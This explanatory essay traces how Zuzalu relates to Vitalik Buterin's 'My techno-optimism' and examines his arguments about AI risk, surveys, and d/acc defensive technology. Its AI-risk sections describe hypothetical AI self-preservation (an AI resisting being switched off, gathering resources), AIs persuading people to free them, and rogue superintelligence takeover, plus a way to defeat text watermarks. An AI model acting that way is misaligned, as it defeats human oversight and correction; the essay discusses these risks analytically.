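# Zuzalu, "My techno-optimism" and the development of d/acc

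## Zuzalu in 2023 and what it contributed to the essay

Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, the second most valuable blockchain, and has written many essays on technology and government. On 27 November 2023 he published "My techno-optimism", an essay of about 10,000 words in which he accepted most of the case for rapid technological progress but made an exception for artificial intelligence. The essay introduced d/acc, his program of speeding up technologies that defend people without concentrating power. The d stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential.

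Six months before publishing "My techno-optimism", Vitalik Buterin hosted Zuzalu, a temporary town in Montenegro where residents debated AI. The documents support a limited connection between Zuzalu and the essay, but they don't show that the essay was a product of the town.

### The dispute over AI in 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the week before. Pause advocates hold more broadly that development of the most advanced AI should stop, at least for a time, because nobody can yet make it safe. Many of them fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task.

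Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which had started on Twitter in 2022, took the opposite view. Its adherents want the world to develop technology, including AI, as fast as possible, because they believe the benefits are enormous and every delay postpones them. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", the best-known statement of a similar outlook. He argued that markets and capitalism were the way to build a better future, attacked what he saw as an ideology of stagnation, and wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths. A month later OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days.

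*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) began with Andreessen's manifesto and treated the OpenAI affair as a similar debate within one company. Fortune (2023) reported the essay as a response to the manifesto. Buterin had some sympathy for both camps but criticized each. He shared the accelerationists' impatience with slow drug approvals, but he thought their enthusiasm for military technology depended on America always being in the right. He complained that the AI safety movement's main message to developers was "you should just stop", which gave them nothing to do. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2024 for the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, told him that he had thrown the essay into "a sort of civil war" among people interested in technology.

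A public dispute that peaked after Zuzalu had closed prompted the essay. The name d/acc, which echoes e/acc, also comes from that dispute.

### Two hundred people at Luštica Bay

A pop-up city is a temporary community whose members live and work in one place for weeks or months. Buterin's pop-up city, Zuzalu, occupied part of Luštica Bay, a resort on the Adriatic coast, from 25 March to 25 May 2023. The organizers had been at work since January, so it was a coincidence that Zuzalu opened three days after the pause letter appeared.

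Buterin (2023), in *Why I Built Zuzalu*, described the format as a step between hacker houses, which hold ten or twenty people for months or years, and conferences, which hold thousands for a week. He wanted two hundred people for two months, long enough that they would stop treating the stay as a break from their lives. He pursued the idea because he thought discussion of new kinds of towns had stayed theoretical for too long. He had written about how a city might use blockchains and, in 2022, had reviewed *The Network State*, in which the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan argues that online communities can acquire territory together and eventually win diplomatic recognition. Four people scouted locations, chose the resort, and brought the price down by renting a hundred apartments at once in the off-season. Buterin himself paid for a substantial part of Zuzalu, according to *Vitalik Buterin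 Exclusive Interview*, which the longevity site Lifespan.io recorded near the end of the event.

The organizers invited about a dozen people, who in turn invited others. They circulated an application form among Ethereum developers and researchers (especially those working on cryptography), people in longevity research and biotechnology, and European rationalists, members of a movement devoted to clear reasoning in which worry about AI has long been common. They also sought out people who studied governance and community building.

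It is less clear whether Buterin set out to recruit people who worked on AI. On Zuzalu's last day, in Bankless' podcast interview *Vitalik Buterin Discusses The 2-Month Zuzalu Experiment* (2023), he said that the AI group "just kind of emerged by itself". In Green Pill's *NN Ep:11 Let a Thousand Societies Bloom with Vitalik Buterin* (2026), however, he listed "people thinking about AI" among the groups he had wanted to bring together. Both accounts can be true if his inviters brought in the AI people. But he gave the 2023 account at the event itself, and after reading it, it is hard to believe that he founded Zuzalu to work on AI risk.

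Figures for Zuzalu's population differ. Buterin gives 200 residents, while Lifespan Research Institute's *Zuzalu* gives about 300, plus a few hundred rotating visitors. AKASHA, a foundation that builds social-network software, counted 823 people in the main chat group by 23 May.

Residents made most of the program themselves. The organizers arranged a healthy breakfast, equipped a meeting room, and put up a web page where any resident could book a slot without asking permission. Residents organized lectures, hackathons and whole conference tracks, along with karaoke and a daily plunge into the cold sea. Most weeks also had a centrally planned theme, such as synthetic biology, network states, longevity or AI, and specialists flew in for it. Buterin came to think the weekly themes were a mistake, because people got too much of one subject for a week and then never heard of it again. He thought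 persistent projects had done better, above all the identity application Zupass, which ran for the full two months.

### What people argued about AI

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Yesh announced an unconference, a meeting whose participants propose the sessions, on existential risks and crypto for 4–6 May. Most sessions were to deal with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. The *AI x Crypto Summit @ Zuzalu* had the same dates and nearly the same subject, and may have been the same event under another name. Its organizers wrote that crypto could be "a powerful counteracting force" to the seemingly uncontrollable acceleration of AI. They planned to explore how cryptography could help train models, explain them, and prove things about how they work. Seed Club Ventures, the investment group that hosted the track, later added a second worry in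 *AI x Crypto Summit at Zuzalu* (2023), that a few large companies were coming to control the development of the underlying models.

Of the documents from Zuzalu, this one comes closest to d/acc. The organizers proposed using one technology to counter the dangers of another, and they liked it because it spreads power out. Their proposal was still much narrower than Buterin's. It covered AI and cryptography but did not include vaccines, clean air, or a general rule for choosing which technologies to speed up.

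On 7 May Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who was also working at OpenAI, gave a talk. In *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson (2023) advised both people who fear an AI-run dystopia and people who fear that AI will kill everyone to start where they can make progress. He argued that a science needs data or a clear mathematical theory, so that researchers have an external way to find out when they are wrong, and that alignment had had neither until very recently. Clear progress now looked possible on several problems, including reading the internals of neural networks, testing models for dangerous abilities, and finding backdoors hidden in models.

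Aaronson's own project was a watermark for text. A language model picks each word partly at random. A secret function can steer those picks so that the text reads just as well, and anyone who holds the secret can later show where it came from. That would help against cheating, spam and impersonation. Aaronson acknowledged that a student could beat the watermark by asking for an essay with the word "pineapple" between each word and the next and then deleting the pineapples, or by asking for the essay in Spanish and translating it. He concluded that this sort of work would be worth doing even if the worst pessimists were right. He also said that he much preferred open research to closed, and that a "Manhattan Project" tends to succeed only when people know exactly what they want to build.

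A watermark against impersonation is a defensive technology, even if it isn't called one, and Buterin shares the dislike of closed, centralized projects. He mentions neither Aaronson nor watermarks in the essay.

Bankless' *Revolutionizing AI* (2023) paired two other participants. Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how superintelligence could go wrong, gave the pessimistic case. Deger Turan, of the AI Objectives Institute, argued that people have to align with one another before they can align AI, and he hoped that AI could help them do it. They also discussed what Turan's field calls epistemic security, which roughly means protecting a society's ability to work out what is true. Buterin discusses a similar idea in the essay, which he calls info-defense, though he credits other projects there and not Turan.

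Soares was also at the center of a quarrel with the longevity researchers, which resembled the national dispute over whether the harm of delaying AI outweighed the risk of extinction. Some of the AI safety people argued that there was no point in extending lives that AI would soon end, or at least that AI safety should come first for funding. The researchers replied that they needed strong AI to solve aging at all. Soares told the reporter from Lifespan Research Institute that he saw no conflict. He said humanity should obviously build strong AI and use it against aging, but the AI should be an ally rather than something that would "kill us as a side effect".

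*Vitalik Buterin Exclusive Interview* records Buterin's own views at this point. He gave a fair restatement of Soares's argument. In this argument, people define what they value, train an AI on ten million examples, and are satisfied with the result, but a machine with far more computing power than they have may still find some weird way to meet the definition that defeats its purpose. Buterin found the problem so abstract that he could not tell how tractable it was. He thought there was some chance that the pessimists were right, but he did not accept that doom was more likely than not, or that everything would clearly be fine. He also worried about a halt to AI. He did not see how anyone would enforce it, thought that countries imposing one on others might start a serious conflict, and pointed out that it would slow longevity research. He found it easier to support slowing down "some specific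 things". When the interviewer asked whether people would merge with AI, he said "probably", and that he was curious about it.

Much of the essay's middle position was already present in May, but the constructive half was missing, apart from one passing remark. Buterin said the few easy routes to destroying the world, such as biolabs, could perhaps be dealt with one at a time "instead of dealing with them on the AI side". This follows the logic of defense, which is to protect the target and worry less about restraining the attacker, but he did not develop the idea.

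It is unclear whether Zuzalu changed Buterin's mind about the danger of AI. The interviewer remarked that being there had helped him see how much thought the pessimists had put into their position. Buterin agreed, but he went on to discuss the arguments rather than Zuzalu, and observed that the pessimists had answered the usual objections ten years earlier. He seems to have known the literature for some time. He thought the AI discussion at Zuzalu had been fruitful "but also kind of chaotic". Many residents were new to the subject, Soares arrived with radical conclusions, and a three-day conference could not close the gap.

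### Zupass, or how to vote without giving a name

"My techno-optimism" mentions Zupass by name. A team from 0xPARC, a foundation for applied cryptography, built Zupass as an identity system for Zuzalu. It relies on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose the residents are voting on whether to ban loud music after eleven, and one of them, Ana, would rather her neighbors not know her opinion. Slightly simplified, the procedure works as follows.

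1. When Ana registers, her phone creates a secret number *s* and computes a fingerprint of it, *c* = H(*s*). H is a hash function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. She keeps *s*, and the organizers add *c* to the list of residents' fingerprints.
2. To vote, she opens Zupoll, a polling application for residents only. Her phone generates a proof of the statement "I know a secret whose fingerprint is on the list". Zupoll can check the proof against the list, but cannot learn from it which fingerprint is hers.
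3. The proof also covers a tag, *t* = H(*s*, *p*), where *p* identifies this particular poll. If Ana tries to vote again, the same tag turns up a second time and Zupoll rejects the vote. In the next poll she gets a different tag, so nobody can link her votes to each other.
4. Zupoll counts her vote. Everyone can see that some resident voted yes, once, and nobody can see that it was Ana.

Ana can show the same kind of proof at a door, as a QR code on her phone. The proof hides her only among the people on the list, so if all of them vote yes, everyone knows how she voted. Zupass prevents the organizers from watching residents vote, but they still decide who is a resident when they draw up the list.

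Buterin says Zupass began as clunky hackathon software and improved quickly because a few hundred people used it every day and complained. Residents built other applications on it, including a message board where every account was a number. Gitcoin, which funds open-source Ethereum projects, reports that three full-time developers maintained Zupass and that it was extended to ticketing and private chats at a follow-up gathering in Istanbul. That gathering ended on 11 November 2023, sixteen days before the essay came out.

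In the essay, Buterin presents Zupass, "incubated at Zuzalu earlier this year", as a working example of what he wants more of: ways for people to show that they are trustworthy without giving up their privacy or depending on a central gatekeeper to decide who is good and who is bad. Later he suggests Zupass stamps, the digital mementos that residents collected, as one way to identify members of the Ethereum community when it holds a vote. Zuzalu gave him an example with real users, but the principle came from elsewhere. He had been interested in zero-knowledge proofs since well before 2023, and his first illustration in the same passage is a digital passport that would let a citizen prove nationality and nothing more.

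### Other traces, and where d/acc came from

The other documented link is Soares, Zuzalu's most prominent pessimist, whom Buterin thanks, among others, "for feedback and review". There is no public record of what his comments changed. The list of thanks extends beyond Zuzalu. It includes Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and longtime funder of AI safety work. Advance publicity for Zuzalu's AI program named Tallinn, which is a reason to suspect a connection but doesn't establish one.

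The town plausibly did more. Buterin lived for two months among people who were arguing about alignment, centralized AI companies and the harm caused by delay, and the essay discusses all three. But he had picked the communities, and he picked ones he already cared about. As a teenager he had read Aubrey de Grey, the best-known advocate of defeating aging. Some residents told the Lifespan.io interviewer that the fields represented at Zuzalu were simply Vitalik's interests. Buterin disputed that, saying that many people had come to those subjects at the same time. Either way, an essay by him would have covered some of the same subjects even if Zuzalu had never happened. We would need a draft or notes from before May 2023 to tell whether Zuzalu influenced the essay or both reflected interests he already had, and none are public.

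The strongest claim, that d/acc took shape at Zuzalu, has no support, and there is some evidence against it. Buterin published *Why I Built Zuzalu* in the magazine Palladium on 6 October 2023, seven weeks before the essay. He discusses network states, digital nomads, diet, universities and monasteries. He praises Zupass and suggests that future gatherings might incubate other technologies in the same way. He does not discuss AI risk or defensive technology. An article about building towns need not mention either, so the omission is weak evidence of what he thought about AI that autumn, but it does show that he was not then presenting Zuzalu as the place where a philosophy of technology began.

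When Buterin explains where d/acc comes from, he names sources other than Zuzalu. In the essay he traces its core idea to differential technology development, an older effective altruist principle of advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. His medical examples come largely from Balvi, a funder started in 2021 that supports work on airborne disease. When Green Pill asked him in 2026 what had moved him to start Zuzalu, he talked about Srinivasan's book, crypto cities and the charter-city movement. Neither Buterin nor any other organizer is known to have said that d/acc began at Zuzalu.

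Vincent Weisser, whom Buterin also thanks in the essay, later organized *d/acc Discovery Day* with Buterin and two others. It took place at Devcon, Ethereum's main conference, in November 2024, a year after the essay was published.

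## The essay's argument about AI risk and superintelligence

Buterin begins "My techno-optimism" with the case against delaying technology. His main evidence is life expectancy, which rose enormously over the past century in both rich and poor countries. The world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward appear as dips on his chart, but the upward trend is much larger. He expects even larger gains if biotechnology advances as much in the next 75 years as computing did in the last 75, so even a decade's delay would mean a great many more deaths. He is also wary of slowing any single sector, because the sectors depend on one another.

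The record is strong evidence about technology as a whole, but weaker evidence about any one technology. Some progress has also come from restraint. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, cited asbestos, DDT and ozone-depleting CFCs as examples of technologies that people did well to restrict or give up.

Buterin makes a similar point about the environment, arguing that version N of a civilization's technology often causes a problem and version N+1 fixes it, but only when people make a deliberate effort. London's air was filthy in the late nineteenth century and still bad enough in 1952 to produce the Great Smog, but it has since become far cleaner. In China he saw the smog of 2014, which by one estimate took more than five years off people's lives, and in 2020 he found the air often as clean as in Western cities. The ozone layer is recovering because governments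 agreed to the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap because decades of worry about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments and companies to fund the research. Buterin therefore disagrees with adherents of e/acc, who expect markets to solve such problems on their own.

### AI as a new kind of mind

Buterin thinks AI is a new type of mind that may overtake people and become the dominant species. The few precedents he offers are humans surpassing monkeys, multicellular life surpassing single cells, the origin of life, and perhaps the Industrial Revolution. People who dismiss worries about AI tend to compare it instead to the printing press, the airplane and contraception, whose opponents turned out to be wrong. In 2024 Buterin conceded to 80,000 Hours that AI had so far been a tool. He was extrapolating from AI repeatedly passing tests that people had proposed as marks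 of humanity.

Most of the argument depends on whether AI is classed as a tool or a rival. If AI remains a tool, the life expectancy record applies to it and delay is mostly harmful. That record is a poor guide if AI becomes a rival, and the few precedents for that case went badly for the weaker side.

The worst outcome Buterin considers is extinction. A pandemic or a nuclear war would leave survivors somewhere to rebuild, but a hostile superintelligence might leave none, even on Mars. His reasoning relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate steps, because a few things are useful for almost any goal. For example, an AI designing better batteries would benefit from more computers and laboratories, and it can't design anything if someone switches it off. So it has a reason to gather resources and protect itself,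 although nobody asked it to. This could bring it into conflict with people, who use many of those resources and might switch it off. An AI that cared about people would not be a danger, but Buterin thinks nobody knows how to instill that goal so that it survives the first unexpected situation.

Buterin admits that this is speculation with many steps. The weakest step is from "resources would help" to "the AI would destroy humanity to get them", which depends on the AI's goals, the resources it already has, and its chances of winning. Buterin doesn't settle whether this step holds, but he claims only that an argument that has held up under more than a decade of scrutiny deserves some worry.

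Buterin also argues that the future might be disappointing even if humans survive superintelligent AI. He asked people for a depiction of a future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in, and by far the most common answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels. Humans in the Culture are comfortable and healthy, and most choose to live for about 400 years. But AIs called Minds run everything, and humans who do something important usually do it on a Mind's behalf, so Buterin considers the humans pets.

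Buterin doubts that people could keep giving AIs orders indefinitely, as they do in *Star Trek*. Humans are slower than the machines and know less, so a civilization that let its AIs decide would outcompete one that insisted on human control. The AIs might also persuade people to free them. Buterin compares them to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old. Given enough time to talk, the adult could probably get the child to sign a paper setting him free.

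Nielsen objected that chess computers are vastly better than people at a very competitive game, yet show no sign of taking over the world championship. This is a fair reply to the claim that superior ability alone brings control. But chess players lose nothing by excluding machines, because the championship exists to find the best human, whereas a company or army that excluded them would lose to one that did not. Buterin's argument depends on this competition, so a world authority strong enough to forbid it could perhaps keep humans in charge.

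Buterin also fears that authority. Rulers could never watch everyone and had to work through subordinates, so even harsh empires had places where opponents could regroup. He thinks AI could remove these limits. OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he worried that a 500-person elite, or a five-person board, could control a country in the same way. He told 80,000 Hours about an early form of this in Russia, where the authorities let a protest happen, use cameras and facial recognition to identify the participants, and knock on their doors days or months later.

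Robot armies would remove another check, the hesitation of people in the chain of command, which has prevented nuclear wars and allowed the Berlin Wall to open. A dictator could get drunk at ten at night, get angry about something on Twitter at eleven, and have an invasion under way before midnight. Nielsen, who had largely missed this point before, agreed that even dictators have needed some consent to fight a war.

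Of the three dangers, authoritarian rule requires the fewest assumptions. It needs neither a superintelligence nor an AI with its own goals, and a perfectly obedient AI makes it worse. The claim that such a regime could last forever is harder to support, because regimes also fall to foreign enemies and quarrels over succession, and Buterin doesn't explain how AI would prevent either. The power to oppress also doesn't always lead to oppression. Nielsen was puzzled that Apple, Google and Microsoft, which know far more about their users than the Stasi knew about East Germans, don't behave much worse than they do.

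### The 5–10% figure

Buterin cites a 2022 survey to show that extinction is a mainstream concern. He writes that researchers on average saw a 5–10% chance that AI "will literally kill us all". He reports the numbers correctly but misdescribes the question the survey asked.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) received 738 replies, a response rate of 17%, from researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Some were asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Others were asked how likely human inability to control AI was to cause this, and their median answer was 10%. In both cases, a researcher who expected people to survive as pets could count that as severe disempowerment, so the figures combine extinction and disempowerment, which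 Buterin treats separately.

The two medians are also hard to reconcile, because loss of control is only one way for AI to cause such an outcome and can't be likelier than all the ways combined. AI Impacts suggested that the cause was noise or people's tendency to find more specific stories more believable. Opinions also varied widely. On another question, about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, 48% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% and 25% gave zero.

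In the most recent published wave, from October 2023, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues collected predictions from 2,778 researchers (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The median answer to the first of the 2022 questions was again 5%, and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The organizers ran another wave in 2024 but had not yet released its results when they published AI Impacts' *FAQ* on their methods.

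Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already expected doom. AI Impacts has a good reply to a different charge, that worried researchers were more likely to respond. It points out that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same 5% median. But this doesn't answer Dietterich's complaint about framing, and probability estimates from people who have hardly thought about a question are weak evidence. Only 21% of the experts surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had heard of instrumental convergence.

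When the 2022 survey presented a similar argument in the words of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, 82% of respondents thought it pointed to an at least moderately important problem, but only 27% thought that problem was more valuable to work on than others in AI. Researchers also emphasize extinction less when they aren't prompted about it. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes an open question to over 4,000 researchers about what worried them most, and the existential threat did not dominate their answers. This is compatible with a 5% median, since a person can think extinction is possible and still worry more about something more likely.

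Worry has grown since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In 2024, Buterin told 80,000 Hours that his own estimate of the risk had fallen from about 10% to 8 or 9%, partly because the previous year's progress had felt slower than he expected. That reason no longer holds, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a year of huge advances in AI's autonomy, its hacking ability and its capacity to speed up AI research.

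Whether a risk of this size justifies delay depends on the delay's benefits and drawbacks. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin told Buterin that an estimate near 10% was almost the most inconvenient one to have. Wiblin would speed up if the risk were one in a thousand and call the current path crazy if it were one in two. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) formalizes the question as how much risk a benevolent planner should accept in return for faster growth.

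A rough calculation, which Buterin doesn't make in the essay, can compare the lives lost by delaying AI with the lives saved by lowering the risk of extinction. Suppose AI would prevent half of all deaths over the next ten years, which is a generous assumption. About 60 million people die each year, so a ten-year delay would mean 300 million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by 300 million ÷ 8 billion, or just under four percentage points. If the starting risk is 5–10%, the extra decade would have to remove roughly 40 to 75% of it. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a far smaller reduction.

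### One AI project, or many?

Many people who worry about AI would like a single international consortium to build superintelligence while everyone else holds back. Others hope for a "pivotal act", in which an AI does one thing to make the world much safer and then stops. Buterin thinks the consortium would in effect become a small world government, and that nobody trusts any institution with that much power.

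Buterin's evidence is nine polls from November 2023, run on three platforms, with a corporation, a government or a multinational body as the possible monopolist. Buterin gives the question in two forms. In one, respondents supposed that a technology was too dangerous to release for anyone to use, and chose between a monopoly on it and a ten-year delay. In the other, they chose between giving one entity a ten-year head start in AI and delaying AI by ten years for everyone. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them.

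Buterin acknowledges that the polls were small, and they did not offer competition under regulation or the status quo as options. The respondents were also self-selected. Nielsen pointed out that Buterin's followers tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run currency, so they would be expected to reject centralized control. Buterin argued that the uniformity of the results made up for the small samples, but nine samples with the same bias will give similar results whatever the wider public thinks. Self-selection can distort results substantially. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of extinction or disempowerment was about 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared with 5% among researchers, though the question differed slightly and came more than two years later.

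Representative polls support part of his claim. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of US adults held that view, while 27% thought the pace about right and 8% too slow. Most also supported some central control. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, although few thought either party had an advantage in handling the issue.

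Buterin gave a better reason to doubt the single project in 2024, when he told 80,000 Hours that people who might accept their own government as the world's AI authority would not accept one chosen at random from the major powers. The project needs the consent of rival states, and each must consider that another might end up in charge.

Opponents of the single project usually prefer polytheistic AI, a world with many competing advanced AIs, none of them dominant. Buterin likes the idea but doubts that it is stable, because he has tried to maintain a similar balance in Ethereum. The computers that run Ethereum can use any of several independent programs, and the community wants none of these to control more than half of the network. One program, Prysm, had a share of over 70%, which fell below 45% only after people coordinated to reduce it. Balance would be harder to achieve in AI because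 the leading developer would have to give up its lead, whereas Ethereum's participants had a common interest in balance.

Buterin told 80,000 Hours that the mathematics of growth adds to the problem. The ratio between two rivals stays constant if both grow exponentially at the same rate, but it widens if a more capable AI also improves itself at a faster rate. Suppose capability *x* grows as d*x*/d*t* = *x*², so that *x*(*t*) = *x*₀/(1 − *x*₀*t*), and the rivals start at 1.1 and 1. The leader's 10% advantage grows to 22% at *t* = 0.5 and 83% at *t* = 0.8, and at *t* = 0.9 the leader is eleven times as capable. In Buterin's worst case, one developer discovers a sudden leap and uses it to find all the other leaps before its rivals do.

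No one knows which curve AI will follow. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, 33% of the researchers who responded thought it likely that AI doing AI research would make progress more than ten times faster within five years, and 46% thought it unlikely. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in 2025, describes this feedback loop as the reason many of them expect AI to outdo every earlier technological revolution. Even so, a speed-up that all the leading companies share need not widen the gaps between them. Nielsen sided with Buterin because information industries so often end with one winner. Buterin adds that even if the balance held, people would still be pets, with many masters instead of one.

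### Merging with the machines

Buterin's preferred route is for people to merge with AI. It starts with ordinary tools, such as image editors in which the artist and the AI take turns improving a draft. The next steps would be brain-computer interfaces, which would cut the delay between a person and a machine from seconds to milliseconds, and biological improvements to the brain. Eventually, people might upload their minds to computers and keep backups to protect themselves from harm. Buterin argues that constant human feedback would also make AI safer, because people would have less reason to leave planning to the machine.

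Buterin concedes that the later steps are strange and irreversible, and that they might favor people who are already powerful. Because brain-computer interfaces would read from and write to people's minds, he wants the work to be led by an open-source movement that takes security seriously rather than by closed companies. Nielsen doubted that this would be enough. He noted that he could in principle rewrite his open-source browser but in practice had to accept what its makers gave him, and he expected people to depend more on toolmakers as technology became part of them.

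Merging would also have to come in time. Buterin gives no dates in the essay. In 2024 he told 80,000 Hours that his timelines for AI ranged from five to 500 years, and he accepted the criticism that much of what he recommends could not be finished in five. Wiblin suspected that merging was a vain hope. The researchers surveyed by Sandkühler and colleagues gave even odds that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the previous year's estimate. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), a nonprofit called the AI Futures Project now wants to delay superintelligence to 2040.

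Even if brain-computer interfaces arrive in time, they might not do what Buterin needs. They speed up communication, but the person still thinks at the speed of a brain, and Buterin expects superintelligence to think a thousand times faster. A machine that waited for human approval would lose to one that did not, as Buterin himself argues in criticizing *Star Trek*. Uploading might avoid this problem, but it is the last and most speculative step. Merging therefore seems to require delaying independent superintelligence for a long time, and Buterin doesn't explain who would do that.

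### Only one try

A commenter on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, objected to the rule that version N+1 repairs the damage of version N. Smog, acid rain and the ozone hole had existed for years before people dealt with them, but if version N can kill everyone quickly, nobody will be left to build version N+1.

This reading of the essay is unfair, since Buterin makes an exception of AI because it might leave no survivors. But the exception acknowledges the problem without solving it. The successes he cites all came after people could see and measure the harm, while the deliberate effort on AI would have to come before the harm and work the first time. Nielsen reached a similar conclusion about d/acc as a whole. It seemed sensible to him in a friendly world, but not sufficient if there are "recipes for ruin", technologies that are easy to make, could destroy civilization, and can be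 controlled only if people never learn how to make them.

Another commenter replied that version N−1 might be enough. If extra computing power brings sharply diminishing returns, a rogue superintelligence would be only somewhat more capable than the AIs people still control, and people with far more computers and weapons could defeat it. This would work if people noticed the rogue AI early and its advantage stayed small. Buterin can't rely on the advantage staying small, because his case against polytheistic AI assumes that a small lead may grow very quickly.

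The objection therefore pushes Buterin toward stopping, at least for a time, and he leaves some room for this despite his unease about slowdowns. After describing the polls, he asks whether agreements to ban research on extremely advanced AI might be more popular than licensing. He would perhaps exempt biomedical AI, and would require developers to open-source the models that remained legal. However, he does not recommend a ban himself. The public may be less willing to support one than his followers are. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

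Buterin also argues that a ban on superintelligence would eventually fail without a world government able to find every small group working on its own graphics cards. A permanent ban would thus require the kind of power he most fears. A temporary ban would require less, since the most advanced systems depend on large numbers of specialized chips, which are easier to find than a few people with laptops. Buterin did not distinguish between permanent and temporary bans in this way in 2023, but his later proposal for a soft pause relies on the difference.

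## What d/acc proposes and whether defense can keep up

Buterin thinks far too many plans to save the world give a small group extreme and opaque power in the hope that the group will use it wisely. His alternative, d/acc, is to speed up technologies that favor the defender, especially those that work without a large central organization. The idea starts from the offense-defense balance, which is whether a technology makes it easier to harm others or to protect against harm. He counts as an attack anything that goes against other people's interests and that they feel a need to react to, including smear campaigns as well as missiles.

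The other meanings of the d follow from defense. Decentralization matters because anyone powerful enough to protect everyone could also oppress them. Democracy is included because Buterin thinks safer societies can have freer governments. Acceleration has to be differential, or faster for some technologies than others, because he doesn't expect people pursuing profit to choose the protective ones.

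### Mountains and mobs

In Switzerland the cantons hold considerable power, voters decide major questions by referendum, and many people don't know who the president is. Buterin attributes the country's survival partly to clever politics and partly to its mountains, which make it hard to invade. He also cites Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia whose stateless peoples, described by the political scientist James C. Scott, stayed independent of lowland rulers. He calls the Eurasian steppe, which has few natural barriers, the exact opposite of a governance utopia. Water can also protect against invasion, and he thinks Switzerland and the island states have the ideal position because they are easy to trade with but hard to conquer.

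These are a few well-chosen cases. Afghanistan's mountains have frustrated several great powers without producing a liberal government. Buterin notes elsewhere in the essay that local strongmen have room to steal and oppress when the central power is far away. The examples support the modest claim that safety from conquest leaves room for free government, which the people living there still have to create.

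Buterin also argues that better defenses reduce the need for policing. If computers are secure, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch each hacker. If vaccines arrive quickly, there is less reason to go after people who spread a disease. Better tools for blocking accounts and detecting scams would give people less reason to fight over censorship. Without such protection, a society has to identify and punish whoever causes the harm, which he thinks is very hard to do democratically.

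Buterin advised on Gitcoin's experiments with quadratic funding, which it uses to distribute grants. If donors give a project *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, its ideal total is (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)², and a matching fund makes up the difference as far as its money allows. One donor who gives $100 produces a total of $100, while a hundred donors who give $1 each produce 100², or $10,000, because the formula rewards wide support. But donors have no way to signal that a project does harm. Buterin writes that, taken to the extreme, a neutral system of this kind would fund both sides of a war.

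In Gitcoin's fourth round, some of the highest earners were Twitter influencers whose contributions some people valued and others disliked. For the fifth round, Buterin proposed negative contributions, which let a user pay $1 to reduce one project's funding and in effect pass that funding to all the other projects. By his own account, "lots of people hated it".

Buterin concluded that groups are much worse at responding to harm than at rewarding good work. He points out that mob justice is the standard example of decentralized government going wrong, and that even very democratic organizations often leave punishment to a central board. Nielsen agreed that people abhor anyone who takes things away, and also cited the unpopularity of short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. Dislike of one feature in one community's grant program is thin evidence about human psychology, but it reflects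 a familiar dilemma, since leaving punishment to a board concentrates power and crowds can be vicious.

Toleration avoids the dilemma when the harm is mainly offense or disgust, and Buterin considers this one of the deep reasons to value freedom. When people can't tolerate a harm, he looks to defensive technology. He concedes that it doesn't suit every case, since nobody wants to live where everyone has to wear body armor.

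### The four domains

Buterin divides defense into the world of atoms, which covers large-scale physical defense and biological defense, and the world of bits, which covers cyber defense and what he calls info-defense.

For large-scale physical defense, Buterin thinks people underrate resilient infrastructure compared with missile shields. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than blast and radiation, so towns that could produce their own food and power would save many lives. The equipment they used would also be of little use to an attacker. His working example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected after Russia's invasion. It is an awkward example for d/acc and fits his criteria less well than local food and power production, because a single company controls it and armies also use it to direct attacks.

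The biological program relies on Balvi, which was funded by a windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency, in 2021. Balvi requires its projects to be open source. It has paid for air filtering and monitoring in India, Sri Lanka and the United States, research on far-UVC light (ultraviolet light that can kill airborne germs and seems to do little harm to skin and eyes), and vaccine projects such as RaDVaC and PopVax. Buterin compares this work to the nineteenth-century water engineering that defeated cholera. Clean water protects people without their having to do anything, and he wants clean air to do the same.

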